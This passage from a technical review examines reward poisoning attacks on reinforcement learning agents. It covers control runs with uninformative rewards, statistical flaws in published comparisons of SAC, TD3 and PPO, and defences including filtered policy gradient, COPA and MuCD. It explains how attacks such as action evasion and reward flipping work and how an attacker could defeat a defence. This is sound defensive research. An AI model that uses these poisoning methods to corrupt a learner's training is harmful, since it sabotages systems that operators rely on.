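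Contamination may not explain everything, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and links training on random rewards to changes in how varied the model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with coin-toss rewards on random text preceded by a maths instruction. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, their models and how they clip updates. It also warns that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

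### Training on an uninformative reward

These cases call for a control run in which the learner gets the same data or task and the same settings, but a reward that carries no information about good behaviour. The control score shows how much performance the learner can reach without useful rewards. Only the difference between the clean score and the control score depends on them, so this formula gives the share of the rewards' contribution that survives an attack:

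(score after attack − control score) / (clean score − control score)

On HalfCheetah medium-expert, ATAC's clean score is 91.5 and its score with zero rewards is 46.4. If an attack lowered the score to 69, ATAC would keep 75% of its clean score but only half of what the rewards had contributed. On Hopper medium, the score with zero rewards is higher than the clean score, so the fraction of the rewards' contribution that ATAC keeps has no sensible value, and the data set is a poor test of robustness.

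Li and colleagues propose training with wrong rewards as a standard check and use the results to measure data bias. They divide an estimate of the best possible return by the gap between that estimate and the lowest return under zero, random and reversed rewards. With 100 as the best normalised score, the measure for ATAC is about 12 on Hopper medium and 1.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. A value of 1 would mean that the worst of the three runs scored zero.

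Control rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, which acts as a survival bonus in any task that ends when the agent falls. Zero rewards avoid this. The experimenter should also leave the falls in the data and choose the learner's settings beforehand, without using the control's true return.

A second control for an online learner on Hopper would be to train it with a constant reward of 1 per step. This would show how much of a score comes from staying upright. TD3's return of 963 under the action inducing attack with a 1% budget is about what a robot would get by standing still for the whole episode.

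Decision Transformer shows why the control matters when comparing algorithms. It was among the most robust learners in Yang, Zhong and colleagues' tests on three medium-replay data sets. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the same three tasks and type of data, it averaged 59.6 with true rewards, 50.6 with zero rewards, 55.6 with random rewards and 53.1 with reversed rewards. The wrong rewards therefore lowered its average by at most 9 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained it separately, but most of its score evidently didn't depend on the rewards.

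The same check is harder to apply to IQL, which also did well in Yang, Zhong and colleagues' tests. Its average score dropped from 54.1 to 22.7 with zero rewards, but deleting the falls reduced its score to 6.1 on Hopper and 0.7 on Walker2d even with true rewards. HalfCheetah has no falls to delete, and there IQL scored 43.7 with true rewards and 36.1 with zero rewards, compared with 35.9 for behaviour cloning.

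## Whether the measured differences between algorithms hold up

Even on a task where the scores clearly depend on the rewards, an experimenter can rank two algorithms only if both faced equally strong attacks and their scores differ by more than ordinary variation between training runs. Most of the evidence on online algorithms comes from Xu and colleagues, who published their budgets, their attack settings and some figures on the spread between runs, so readers can check both conditions.

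### Budgets on different tasks

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues explain that they scaled the budgets to give attacks similar power on different tasks. For each task, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest returns a policy can get by the maximum episode length, which gives an average reward range per step. They then set the per-step budget B to several times that range.

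| Task | B | Reward range per step | B ÷ range per step | Full-sized changes per episode (E ÷ B) | E ÷ range of returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 42 | 12 | 3.5 | 150 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 25 | 4 | 6.25 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 5 | 5.0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Swimmer | 0.8 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 100 | 0.67 |
| CartPole | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 200 | 0.67 |
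| MountainCar | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 80 | 2.00 |
| Acrobot | 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 125 | 1.25 |

The largest change an attacker can make to a reward, relative to the range of ordinary rewards, is nearly twice as big on Swimmer as on HalfCheetah. Changing 1% of the rewards by this amount moves the average reward by 6.7% of the range on Swimmer and 3.5% on HalfCheetah. An algorithm that performs better under attack on HalfCheetah may do so only because the attack there is weaker.

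The episode budget E varies too. Xu and colleagues meant to keep it below the range of returns, but it is 1.25 times the range on Acrobot and twice the range on MountainCar. MountainCar episodes last at most 200 steps, so the attacker can change 40% of an episode there, compared with 10% on Hopper.

Equal ratios wouldn't make the attacks equally strong either, because the gain from ignoring a penalty also depends on the task. On Hopper, a single well-chosen action can prevent a fall that would reduce the discounted reward by about 15 times B. A single action on HalfCheetah rarely matters as much.

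### How many actions the attacker penalises

The action evasion attack penalises actions within a set radius of the target policy's action, and the action inducing attack penalises actions outside it. The radius differs by task. Xu and colleagues write that they chose radii between 0.3 and 0.75, but the values they list run from 1.0 to 2.2 and are evidently raw distances. When an action consists of n torques between −1 and 1, two actions can be at most 2√n apart. Dividing the listed values by this maximum gives radii of 0.31 to 0.78.

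Similar scaled radii still cover very different shares of the action space, because volume depends on the number of dimensions. The table gives the share of all possible actions that lie within the radius of the target action. The lower figure is for a target action in a corner of the action space, with every torque at its limit, and the higher figure is for one with every torque at zero.

| Task | Evasion radius, raw (scaled) | Share penalised | Inducing radius, raw (scaled) | Share left unpenalised |
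| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 (0.41) | 8% to over 99% | 1.5 (0.31) | 1% to 65% |
| Hopper | 2.0 (0.58) | 52% to 100% | 1.1 (0.32) | 9% to 67% |
| Walker2d | 2.2 (0.45) | 14% to over 99% | 1.5 (0.31) | 1% to 65% |
| Swimmer | 2.2 (0.78) | 89% to 100% | 1.0 (0.35) | 20% to 79% |

Action evasion leaves the learner at most 11% of its actions on Swimmer, but on HalfCheetah it can leave 92% or almost none, depending on the target policy. When the ban covers every action on Hopper, the attack rewards falling early and would use up a 1% budget within about 6,000 steps, because the early episodes are too short to reach the limit of 100 changes. This is very different from banning one region of actions throughout training.

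This could affect even the comparison of SAC and TD3 on Hopper, where both learners faced the same budgets and radii. In the first version, Xu and colleagues used an untrained network from a different algorithm than the learner's as the random target policy, pairing TD3 with SAC on this task. If they kept that procedure, TD3 had to avoid the actions of an untrained SAC policy, and SAC had to avoid those of an untrained TD3 policy. The share of actions to avoid may have differed between the two learners.

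The radii were also chosen because they lowered returns, and the effect of the radius was studied using TD3 on Hopper as the example. If those tests influenced the choice of radius for Hopper, the attack was tuned against TD3 and then reused on SAC, which would make SAC look more robust than it is.

### Best, average and final returns

Xu and colleagues score each run by its best return, which can reverse the ranking that final performance would give. If one learner climbs to 3,000 and then collapses to 50, while another rises slowly to 1,800 and stays there, the first scores higher even though its final policy is far worse.

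The reason for using the best policy is that a learner might report the policy it estimates to be best. But the learner receives only poisoned rewards, so it can't reliably identify the best policy. An operator could do so by testing every policy on true rewards, but without such tests would probably deploy the final policy.

The best return also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of robustness. SAC's average of 2,220 under action evasion at 1% could mean that it kept hopping despite the penalties, or that it learned to hop only after the attacker's budget ran out. Training curves that mark when the budget ran out would show which happened.

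Taking a maximum also favours learners with erratic returns. With 4,000 steps per epoch, a run of 600,000 steps has 150 evaluations, and the highest of 150 independent normal draws is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A learner whose return fluctuates around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 400 would score a little over 2,000, beating one that stays at 1,500. Successive policies resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve learning algorithms, describes a related bias. Each winning program's recorded score was the maximum over many candidates, and in fresh tests the winners scored lower on 7 of 9 tasks.

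Scoring only the final policy has the opposite problem, because training may end at an unlucky moment. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of two DQN variants still fluctuated near the end of training, and scoring only the last checkpoint widened the spread between seeds. Averaging the returns of the last 10 or 20 checkpoints would give a steadier score that still roughly describes what the operator ends up with.

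An average over all of training, like the one used to compare action evasion with VA2C-P, also depends on how fast the agent learns. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) keeps evaluation during training separate from evaluation of a fixed policy afterwards. The two PPO results on Swimmer that seemed to conflict earlier also differ in what they measure, since one uses the best policy and the other uses the average over training.

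### The spread between runs

Xu and colleagues report each average return on Hopper with what they call the variance over 10 runs. For SAC under action evasion at 1%, the average is 2,220 and the reported variance is 1,134. If 1,134 is a variance, the standard deviation is only about 34 points, so nearly every run ended within about 70 points of the average. If it is instead a standard deviation, the returns varied widely between runs.

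The reported spreads are much more likely to be standard deviations than variances. Under the uniform random attack, SAC averaged 3,355 with a spread of 296 at a 1% budget, and 3,492 with a spread of 90 at 2%. If the spreads were variances, the 137-point gain would be about 22 times its standard error, so doubling the attacker's budget would almost certainly have helped the learner, which is unlikely. If they are standard deviations, the gain is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

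The next table gives SAC's lead over TD3 with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals assume that the printed figures are standard deviations and allow the two algorithms to have different spreads.

| Attack | Step budget | SAC's lead over TD3 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action evasion | 0.1% | 20 | −100 to 140 |
| Action evasion | 0.5% | 490 | −160 to 1,140 |
| Action evasion | 1% | 2,061 | 1,240 to 2,880 |
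| Action evasion | 2% | 32 | −50 to 120 |
| Action inducing | 0.1% | −55 | −150 to 40 |
| Action inducing | 0.5% | 417 | −200 to 1,030 |
| Action inducing | 1% | 1,261 | 460 to 2,070 |
| Action inducing | 2% | 1,400 | 780 to 2,020 |

If the figures were variances, all eight differences would be far too large to be due to chance, including TD3's small lead in the fifth row. Treated as standard deviations, they establish SAC's lead in three rows. After a strict correction for making eight comparisons, two of those leads remain clear and the third, under action inducing at 1%, is borderline. The difference on Hopper is therefore probably real for these settings, but the data do not establish a lead at a 0.5% budget, and the estimate that SAC needs 1.7 times TD3's budget is very rough.

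These intervals assume that the averages are roughly normal, which is doubtful with ten runs that may fall into two groups. Five runs at about 3,300 and five at about 1,140 would match SAC's average and standard deviation at 1%, though other distributions would fit too. Half the robots would then hop almost normally, half would do little better than standing still, and none would score near the average of 2,220. *RLDISCOVER* reports a clear case of such a split on MountainCar, where a run either solves the task at about −130 or fails at exactly −200. One program averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten.

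For results like these, an experimenter should show every run or at least report the share that failed. That share is also uncertain. If 5 of 10 runs fail, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 19% to 81%. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, has become a popular summary because outliers hardly affect it, but for the same reason it can hide successful attacks. If eight runs score 3,400 and the two successfully attacked runs score 50, the interquartile mean is still 3,400. In a security test, an operator would also want the average of the worst runs.

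### How many runs are enough

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), researchers usually run each experiment 3 to 10 times because more runs would take too much computation. The offline comparisons of IQL, CQL and other learners used four or five runs per score.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how much the number of seeds matters. With 3 seeds, the confidence bands of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, and their order was unclear. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with 2 seeds to 40% with 3 and 22% with 5. But a narrow interval from three runs can be due to chance. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

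An experimenter can estimate the number of runs in advance. For two learners with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a true difference Δ, the usual calculation gives

runs per learner = 7.85 · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates how many seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. By the same calculation, confirming a 490-point lead for SAC on Hopper at a 0.5% budget would take about 28 runs of each learner.

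The two versions of Xu and colleagues' paper also differ on one task. In the first version, action evasion with a random target failed only once, against double dueling DQN on LunarLander. The published version gives dueling DQN on LunarLander as an example of a failed attack. One of them may contain a labelling error, but readers could reach different conclusions about which DQN variant held up better on LunarLander, depending on which version they read.

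### The same algorithm in different code

Implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three of them beat human performance in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. They traced the differences mainly to details of the code. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the study's three outcomes reversed.

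None of these runs involved poisoning, but some of the implementation differences would matter to an attacker. In a pilot study of DQN, Hundal and colleagues found that the Stable Baselines3 library starts reducing random exploration immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later. A Dopamine agent would therefore keep trying penalised actions for longer and use up the attacker's budget sooner. An experimenter who compared one algorithm from each library could mistake the effect of these exploration schedules for a difference between the algorithms.

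Xu and colleagues' PPO code and Sun and colleagues' PPO code gave different results on Swimmer even without an attack, so any difference in how the two versions respond to poisoning could also come from the implementation.

Reward processing can have an especially direct effect on an attack. Standard Atari wrappers replace each reward with its sign, so a reward of 3.5 becomes +1. If an attacker first subtracts 25, the learner receives −1 instead of −21.5, so the attack lowers the reward it receives by only 2. Subtracting 4 would have the same effect. Sign clipping therefore protects against a few enormous changes but makes small ones more effective. It also hides the difference between true rewards of 3.5 and 1.

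Stable Baselines3 has another wrapper, which divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return and by default clips the result at ±10. If that standard deviation is 100, a reward of 3.5 becomes 0.035 and a 25-point penalty becomes 0.25. Scaling alone therefore leaves the penalty about seven times as large as the ordinary reward. At that scale, clipping would affect only poisoned rewards beyond ±1,000. It could limit an attack with no per-step budget, such as SleeperNets, but not action evasion on Hopper.

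The experimenter also has to apply the attack at the right point. Subtracting 25 after the wrapper has scaled the rewards would make the penalty 100 times stronger than subtracting it before. The Spinning Up code that Xu and colleagues used doesn't scale or clip rewards by default, so their learners probably received each penalty in full. The same algorithms might rank differently if implemented with another library.

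### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out how much of the difference comes from the algorithm, researchers would have to train every learner on every task. A reasonable start would be to train DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on all four robots, using one library and the same reward processing. Adding a version of Hopper that continues after a fall would show how much of the difference depends on early termination. The work of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues is a reason to include tasks that differ in how easily an attacker can install a bad policy, although their test applies directly only to linear learners.

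The researchers could set each radius so that the attack penalises the same share of randomly chosen actions on every task, and use the same target policies for all learners. They could scale B by the reward range per step, but they should also try several values of B, because no single scaling makes attacks equally strong. For each value, they would vary the step budget from zero to a level that ruins every learner. This would show the budget at which each learner loses half its clean return, and whether the ranking changes as the budget grows. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes tests at different budgets and against an adaptive attack, though for a different kind of learner.

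One fixed attack on all learners would show how they compare against an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm. A second round should tune the attack to each learner, with the same number of trial runs for each, and then measure the damage on new seeds. Otherwise a learner could rank as the most robust only because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. The attacks tried should include the targeted attack by Xu and Singh, since it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. VA2C-P could serve as an extra test for PPO.

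Each seed should have its own target policy, shared by all the learners, so that an unusually harmful target affects them all. The researchers could then compare learners seed by seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a permutation test for paired results, which checks how often randomly reversing the signs of the differences produces a total at least as extreme as the observed one. With ten pairs there are only 1,024 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002. The paper also treats training seeds, not test questions, as the independent units. The same reasoning applies to robots, because testing one trained robot in 100 episodes measures how good that robot is but not how well another training run would turn out.

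Testing four learners on four robots with two attacks, six step budgets and 20 seeds would take 3,840 runs for one value of B. At 600,000 steps each, that's about 2.3 billion steps, far fewer than the 80 billion that *CRAX*'s test of 20 seeds on eight tasks implies for a single method. But CRAX is designed for speed, and off-policy learners such as TD3 update their networks so often that each step takes much more computing time. Researchers could save time by first finding the budgets where performance drops and running most of the seeds there.

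The researchers should report final, average and best returns, along with a control trained on an uninformative reward. Different patterns in the results would support different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| SAC needs a larger attack than TD3 on every task, even after tuning | The algorithm |
| All learners fail at similar budgets, but those budgets differ greatly between tasks | The task |
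| SAC leads on some tasks and TD3 on others, whatever the library or outcome measure | A combination of algorithm and task |
| The ranking changes with the library, the outcome measure or the scaling of B | The benchmark or the way researchers use it |

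## Defences, and what they were tested against

DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO were not designed to resist attackers, but researchers have built defences that can be added to a learner. Like an algorithm, a defence can look strong just because its designers tested it against a weak attack. No defence can enable a learner that sees only poisoned rewards to distinguish between two worlds in which those poisoned rewards are the same.

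### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for finite tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. They consider broken sensors and deceived supervisors as well as hijacked reward channels, and allow the corruption to change a state's true reward to any other value. Every such world has a mirror world, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. The learner behaves identically in both, so its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1.

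Suppose a learner always observes a reward of 0.9 for action A and 0.2 for action B. If these rewards are true, choosing B loses 0.7 per step. If each observed reward is instead one minus the true reward, the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, and choosing A loses 0.7 per step. A learner that chooses each action with equal probability loses 0.35 per step on average in either case, and no learner can guarantee a smaller loss. In general, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

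Extra information can show the learner which action is better. If the learner knows that the attacker can't change a reward by more than 0.3, then A is worth at least 0.6 and B at most 0.5, so A is better. If a clean source, such as an auditor, confirms that A really gives 0.9, the learner can rule out the mirror world. The learner may also know what kind of attack to expect. Every defence below relies on a bound, a clean source or a known form of attack.

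The assumption has to be strong enough, though. Everitt and colleagues consider tasks in which some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. They show that learners that reason about the likely corruption in the standard Bayesian way can still do almost as badly as possible, even in easy environments. They have more success with agents that get information about a state's reward from elsewhere, so that the agents don't have to rely on a corrupt state for information about its own reward.

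They also propose an agent that picks at random among the states whose observed reward is high enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are corrupt and 200 uncorrupted states have a true reward of at least 0.8. If the 10 corrupt states falsely show the maximum reward, an agent that maximises observed reward picks one of them. An agent that picks at random from the 210 states with an observed reward of at least 0.8 lands on a corrupt one less than 5% of the time. The drawback is that it gives up the best state even when nobody has tampered with the rewards.

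### Working backwards from a known attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic rely on knowing the form of the attack. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* deals with the economical attacker described earlier, who changes the rewards no more than is needed to put the target policy ahead by a chosen margin. The size of the attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the poisoned rewards, and reasons backwards:

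1. It computes the best policy under the poisoned rewards. If there was an attack, this is the target policy.
2. It looks at policies that depart from the target in a single state and finds those that trail it by exactly the attacker's margin. An attacker who changes no more than necessary would stop there, so these departures may be much better than they look.
3. It works out which true reward functions could have led to the poisoned one, and chooses the policy whose worst return across all of them is highest.

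Write ψ for the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The possible true reward functions are then

true reward = poisoned reward + Σ αᵢ (ψᵢ − ψ†), with every αᵢ ≥ 0

where ψ† belongs to the target policy and each ψᵢ to one of the suspicious departures. The learner doesn't know the αᵢ. It therefore considers only policies for which each term of the sum adds to the return or leaves it unchanged, and picks the one with the highest poisoned return. The true return of this policy is guaranteed to be at least as high as its poisoned return. The learner can find it efficiently, because the objective and all the constraints are linear.

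In the earlier task, for example, the two actions are worth 1 and 0.5. To make the second better by 0.1, the attacker lowers the first to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.8. The defence then requires the learner to take the first action at least as often as the second.

| Policy | Poisoned return per step | True return per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the first action | 0.7 | 1 |
| Always the second action (target) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
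| Each action half the time (defence) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The defence recovers half of the loss. If the true rewards had been 0.7 and 0.8, the learner would have behaved the same way and earned 0.75 instead of 0.8, so the defence slightly reduces reward when there is no attack.

Banihashem and colleagues also give an example with four states, in which the best policy has a true score of 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03. (The caption gives −0.42 as the score under the poisoned rewards, but the improvement reported there makes sense only if it is the true score.) They derive a condition under which the defence's shortfall is bounded in terms of the target policy's, and show that when the condition fails, the defence can do worse than the target policy.

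The attacker in this model doesn't know about the defence and has no reason to change the rewards more than necessary. An attacker who did know could defeat the defence by making a larger change. In the two-action task, suppose the learner assumes a margin of at most 0.2, and the attacker lowers the first action's reward to 0.2 instead of 0.7. The second action now leads by 0.6, which is more than the learner expects from an attack, so it treats the rewards as unaltered and takes the second action every time. The defence then has no effect, though the attacker has to make about twice as large a change.

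### Learners that expect corruption

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika and colleagues, 2023) addresses online defence against an attacker who can respond to what the learner does. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, describe the approach as a bandit game with no-regret algorithms. The protection this gives depends on the strategy that regret is measured against, which in a standard bandit game is the best fixed option. If every fixed option does badly against the attacker, low regret doesn't guarantee a good true return.

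Other defences assume that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of episodes. They let the learner treat possible corruption as a reason to keep exploring, an approach that Xu and colleagues consider promising. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) discusses a method by Lykouris and colleagues that tolerates false rewards and false transitions in C episodes without knowing C. In finite tasks, its regret over T episodes grows roughly as C√T. With a million episodes, √T is 1,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee once the attacker corrupts 1,000 episodes, or 0.1% of the total. In linear tasks, the regret grows as C²√T, and the guarantee is lost at about 32 corrupted episodes. Zhang and colleagues add that the method's layered structure makes it hard to implement.

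Zhang and colleagues instead let the attacker corrupt a fixed share ε of all episodes, however long training lasts. The attacker knows the task and the algorithm, including its defence. It sees everything that has happened so far and can replace rewards and next states with anything.

Some loss is unavoidable here too. Zhang and colleagues construct two tasks that no single policy can solve well together, and an attacker who can make either task look like the other. For any algorithm, there is therefore a task on which it has at least a 1/4 probability of falling short of the best value by more than ε/(2(1 − γ)). With ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.5, compared with a highest possible value of 100. The argument is the same as the mirror-world one, but the unavoidable loss is small because the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of episodes.

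### Filtering the policy gradient

They start from natural policy gradient, the method that TRPO approximates. In the version they analyse, the learner fits a linear model to observed returns and shifts its policy towards actions with higher fitted values. If the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, a small share of bad episodes can distort the fit only by a limited amount, and the loss grows at most as √ε. A single bad episode can distort the fit by any amount if its rewards can be arbitrarily large.

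Filtered policy gradient deals with this by using a robust method, SEVER, to fit the model:

1. The learner fits the model to all samples in the batch.
2. For each sample, it computes the gradient of the error, which shows how hard and in which direction that sample pulls on the fit.
3. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and gives each sample a score that grows with the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
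4. It removes samples with high scores, fits the model again, and repeats until the pulls no longer vary too much.

The filter removes samples that distort the fit, so an odd reward that hardly affects it can stay. The loss then grows at most as ε^(1/4), where ε is the share of corrupted episodes, even if the false rewards are unbounded. Halving this bound requires ε to fall by a factor of 16, compared with 4 when the false rewards are bounded.

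The proofs assume that values are linear in known features, that there are few actions, and that training starts from states that cover those a good policy would visit. The bounds are also loose: with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, both exceed 100, the highest possible value, so they show how the damage scales but can't predict how much a robot would lose. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores for itself, so it doesn't need such starting states. Its loss can grow as d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. Since 0.01^(1/7) is about 0.52, this bound guarantees nothing even with two features.

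For the robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues put the filter inside TRPO. In each batch, the learner runs four rounds of filtering and removes ε/2 of the samples each time, so with ε = 1% it discards 2% of the data. It also uses the remaining data to fit its value network. The theorem doesn't require a known ε, but this version needs an upper bound on ε to set how much data to remove.

Filtered policy gradient was tested on six MuJoCo tasks with three seeds each. The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by flipping the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, using whichever scale did the most damage to each learner. Ordinary TRPO failed completely on all six tasks, and the most damaging scale was always 64. Filtered policy gradient did about as well as unattacked TRPO, with or without the attack, so discarding 2% of clean data did not visibly reduce performance.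 On Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO also performed well under attack at scales of 1, 2 and 4.

The attacker adapted to the learner only by choosing the scale. The proof covers an attacker who knows how the filter works and tries to get past it, but the experiment didn't include one.

### What the reward-flipping test showed

Xu and colleagues argue that the attack in this test was too weak, and that such tests can give a false sense of security. They tried reward flipping with a step budget of 1% and no limit on the size of a change. On Hopper, TD3 still reached 3,157 under this attack, compared with 3,502 without it, and SAC reached 3,521, compared with 3,496 without it. Action evasion with the same step budget did far more damage.

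Xu and colleagues only changed the sign of the rewards, so these figures don't show that the attack on TRPO was weak. Changing the sign corresponds to a scale of 1, which TRPO had also withstood on Humanoid. The table shows why the scale matters. It gives the average reward the learner receives for behaviour with a true reward of r, if the attacked episodes are otherwise like the rest. The last column is for one batch of 25,000 steps, the size Zhang and colleagues used, in which the attacker has corrupted one of the 25 full-length episodes.

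| Scale | Average over all of training | Average in a batch with one attacked episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98r | 0.92r |
| 4 | 0.95r | 0.80r |
| 16 | 0.83r | 0.32r |
| 64 | 0.35r | −1.60r |
| 100 | −0.01r | −3.04r |

At a scale of 1, the attack shrinks the rewards by 2% and does not change the ranking of policies. Even at a scale of 64, good behaviour still receives more reward over training as a whole. But within an affected batch, the single false episode outweighs the other 24, so that update moves the policy in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as reversing the direction of learning, which is true on average only above a scale of 99. They show a TRPO cheetah that learned to run backwards at a scale of 100.

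Xu and colleagues' broader criticism is still valid, because large scales also make the false rewards easy to find. A cheetah that earns 10 points per step would receive −640. Zhang and colleagues report that their filter caught more of the false data as the scale increased. An outlier filter therefore works best against the same attack that hurt ordinary TRPO most, so the test shows little about false rewards that are harder to spot.

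Action evasion would be harder to filter out for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is defined in terms of corrupted episodes, while Xu and colleagues' budget is defined in terms of steps. An attacker who changes 1% of steps, spread evenly over 1,000-step episodes, makes about ten changes in each, so every episode counts as corrupted under the guarantee. Second, action evasion tends to make many of its changes early. If half the samples in the first batches are corrupted, the filter still removes only 2% of each batch. The remaining corrupted samples could then dominate the fit and make uncorrupted samples look like the outliers.

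Xu and colleagues didn't run action evasion or action inducing against filtered policy gradient, so their results don't show that it fails.

An attacker with no limit on the number of steps it can poison could flip every reward. An efficient learner would then find the worst policy, which on HalfCheetah means running backwards as fast as it can. No defence can prevent this without outside information, because the flipped rewards are the same as those of an unpoisoned task with the opposite goal. Flipping every reward could still measure how much harm false rewards can do on a task, as the offline tests with all rewards reversed do. It couldn't rank defences, because the learner that did best on the flipped rewards would do worst on the real task.

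### Certificates from voting

A certified defence gives a computable guarantee against any attack with a given amount of poisoning, even if the attacker knows the defence. *COPA* was the first to offer such a guarantee for offline learners in general. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how many recorded episodes the attacker can add, remove or replace.

The learner uses a fixed hash function to assign each episode in the data set to one of several parts. The assignment depends only on the episode itself, so changing one episode can't move the others. The learner then trains a separate policy on each part. In each state, the agent takes the action that the most policies choose.

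Adding or removing an episode affects only one part, so K such changes can alter at most K of the policies. Each altered policy can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The agent's action is therefore certain to stay the same if the gap is larger than 2K. Suppose 50 policies vote in a state, with 34 for "left", 12 for "right" and 4 for "stay". The gap is 22, so the action survives any 10 additions or removals. Replacing an episode counts as one removal and one addition, so the action survives five replacements. (If the hash function ignored the rewards, an episode with only false rewards would stay in the same part and count once.)

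This protection can fail when the vote is close at a critical moment, such as when the ball arrives in the video game Pong and a single bad move can lose the point. *COPA* therefore adds two more voting rules, which sum the votes from the last few states on the assumption that good actions don't change much from one moment to the next. One rule uses a fixed number of states, and the other chooses the number that gives the widest average gap in votes.

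To guarantee a minimum return, the method has to work out every action the poisoned agent could take in each state and follow all the resulting paths. This is possible only if there are finitely many actions and the environment responds in the same way every time, so the method doesn't apply to robots with continuous torques. Splitting the data also leaves each policy with less to learn from. Dividing 1,000 episodes into 50 parts gives each policy about 20, and the guarantee doesn't measure how much this lowers ordinary performance.

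*COPA* covers three environments and three offline learning algorithms, and concludes that the different certificates imply differences in intrinsic robustness. The certificates are a narrower measure, because they depend on how strongly policies trained on different parts of the data agree. An algorithm whose results vary a lot from one part to another gets a weak certificate, even if a single policy trained on all the data would be hard to poison. The different certificates are therefore not direct evidence that robustness depends on the algorithm and the task.

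### Certificates from noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) remove several of these restrictions in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MuCD, covers continuous actions and environments with randomness. They distinguish between an attacker who interferes while the data are being recorded, and so can affect everything that follows in the episode, and one who edits individual transitions afterwards. Offline reward poisoning is usually the second kind.

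MuCD uses differential privacy, a technique for keeping a trained model from revealing any one person's data. The learner adds carefully chosen noise to its updates, so that changing a few records hardly alters the probability of ending up with any particular policy. A technique that hides the influence of individual records also limits what an attacker can achieve by falsifying them. If returns lie between 0 and b, the guarantee in its simpler form is

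expected return after poisoning ≥ e^(−λ) · (expected return on clean data − bq)

where λ measures how much the permitted changes can affect the outcome, and q is a small allowance for exceptions. (Liu and colleagues write ε and δ.) For b = 100, a clean return of 80, λ = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the poisoned return is at least 48.

In the basic form of differential privacy, λ grows in proportion to the number of changed records. To keep about half the return after 1,000 changes, λ must be at most 0.69, or 0.00069 per record. A learner can get a per-record value this low by adding more noise or using more data. The clean return in the formula is that of a policy trained with the noise, so any return lost by adding noise to ordinary training is in addition to the loss the formula allows for poisoning.

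Liu and colleagues report that they can limit the fall in performance to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. In a data set of a million transitions, those shares would be 70,000 and 80. The improvement is very large, though the two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because *COPA* counts episodes and MuCD can count either episodes or transitions. Tests of robust offline algorithms such as robust IQL corrupted 30% of transitions, far more than either certificate covers, but without targeting particular ones.

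A certificate can also greatly understate how much return an agent would keep under attack. MuCD's guarantee must hold for the worst possible edits to states, actions and rewards together. An attacker who can change only rewards has fewer options, so an agent may keep far more than half its return.

### Clipping and statistical filters

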